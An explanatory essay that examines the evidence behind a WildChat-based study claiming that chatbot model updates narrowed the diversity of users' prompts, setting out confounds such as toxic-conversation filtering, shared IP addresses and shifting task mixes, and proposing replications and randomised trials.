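The model that listed users' concepts read the assistant's replies as well as the users' messages. It had instructions to keep the two apart, but it also listed concepts that users only implied, and a reply could easily affect its guess about what a user meant. New versions of an assistant can bring up different subjects, so some of the change in the listed concepts at an update could come from the assistant's text.

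Users may also change how they write prompts. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that spelled out the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points, replaced by prompts that left ChatGPT to infer it. Shorter hints contain fewer concepts for a program to identify, so it has to infer more. This comparison covers a longer period than the lock-in study, so the effect within a single year may be smaller.

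For these reasons, the study is evidence about the mix of subjects in WildChat. Lineage diversity could fall because people's values were growing more alike, but it could also fall without any change in values.

### What else changed with each version

Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to write something rose from 22.8% of WildChat conversations to 55.3% between spring 2023 and late summer 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. A gradual shift like this in the mix of tasks could produce the year-long trends in diversity, though it shouldn't create a sudden kink.

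A new model version can abruptly change the tasks people bring to it. Programmers may arrive if it writes better code, and people may leave if it refuses to write the stories they want. Zhao and colleagues found a sharp drop in toxic replies after June 2023 and attributed it mainly to OpenAI's update on 27 June. That update is almost certainly the first GPT-3.5 update in the lock-in study, and the one for which the study's results were most consistent.

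That drop may have affected the data even if users wrote the same messages. The public version of a later WildChat release contains only conversations that had not been flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). The version that Qiu and colleagues used has about 200,000 fewer conversations than Zhao and colleagues' full collection, probably because toxic conversations were removed from it too. If a user asked for a story about a corrupt priest, for example, the old version of the model might write something obscene and the conversation would be left out of the public data, while the new version might write a milder story and the conversation would stay in. The update would then change which users' messages researchers can see, on the same date when they are looking for a change.

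Even without this problem, the study can't separate the effect of newer human data, which the hypothesis is about, from other differences between versions, because it has no record of what OpenAI trained each version on. Qiu and colleagues point out that rival companies didn't release models on the same dates, but they accept that something else that changed over time could have caused the kinks. They describe the results as early-stage evidence. Running the same analysis on dates without an update, as suggested earlier for platform changes, would show how often kinks of this size appear when no update has happened.

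### Did individual users change?

The kinks appear in all users' messages taken together, so they could come from newcomers. The per-user regression is meant to rule this out, but it adjusts for time with a straight line. Since the number of past updates can only rise over time, if heavy users' interests narrowed faster towards the end of the year for some unrelated reason, the difference could show up in the regression as an effect of the updates.

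The study also treats each internet address as one person, which causes the mix-ups described earlier. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. *PromptPrint* (2026), which tries to recognise WildChat users by their prompts, points out that much of the effect of these mix-ups is noise. But a shared address can also produce a false narrowing, for example if 50 students at one university all ask about the same books before an exam.

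The regression relies on heavy users, who are the most likely to be several people sharing an address. When analyzing the later and larger release, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, including every address with more than 161 conversations. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. Some of the most active 1% of users in the lock-in study may well have been shared addresses too.

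After applying this filter, Hicke and Tomlinson found no sign that WildChat users were narrowing their range of tasks and subjects. The range widened over time for people with low or moderate activity and didn't change significantly for the most active users. Qiu and colleagues found a somewhat similar split in an exploratory analysis, where diversity fell with use among heavy users and rose among light users. They suspect that light users who found GPT unhelpful had stopped using it, which would make those who remained look more varied.

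### Later evidence and proposed trials

The closest later studies use WildChat but measure other things. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined the opening messages of 7,955 users, separating each user's wording from the task. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, but they kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate. Different users' phrasing did not become more alike. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again.

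These results are evidence against a general narrowing, but they don't refute the lock-in hypothesis. Phrasing is different from ideas, and choosing to move to GPT-4 is different from having one's usual model updated.

Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why diversity fell after the updates, and they call for randomised trials. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots and follow users for longer. Outside researchers could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for a random half of them. Such a trial could test whether the replies narrow what people write about, and could include the values questionnaire suggested earlier. Qiu and colleagues also want simulations in which new evidence arrives while the artificial users consult the authority.

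A replication would take fewer resources. The later WildChat release runs to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and o1. Many of its version changes came after the period Qiu and colleagues analysed, so they would provide a fairer test of the hypothesis. The researchers would need to choose the measure, the dates and the filter for templated prompts before looking at the results, especially because the later data contain bursts of such prompts.
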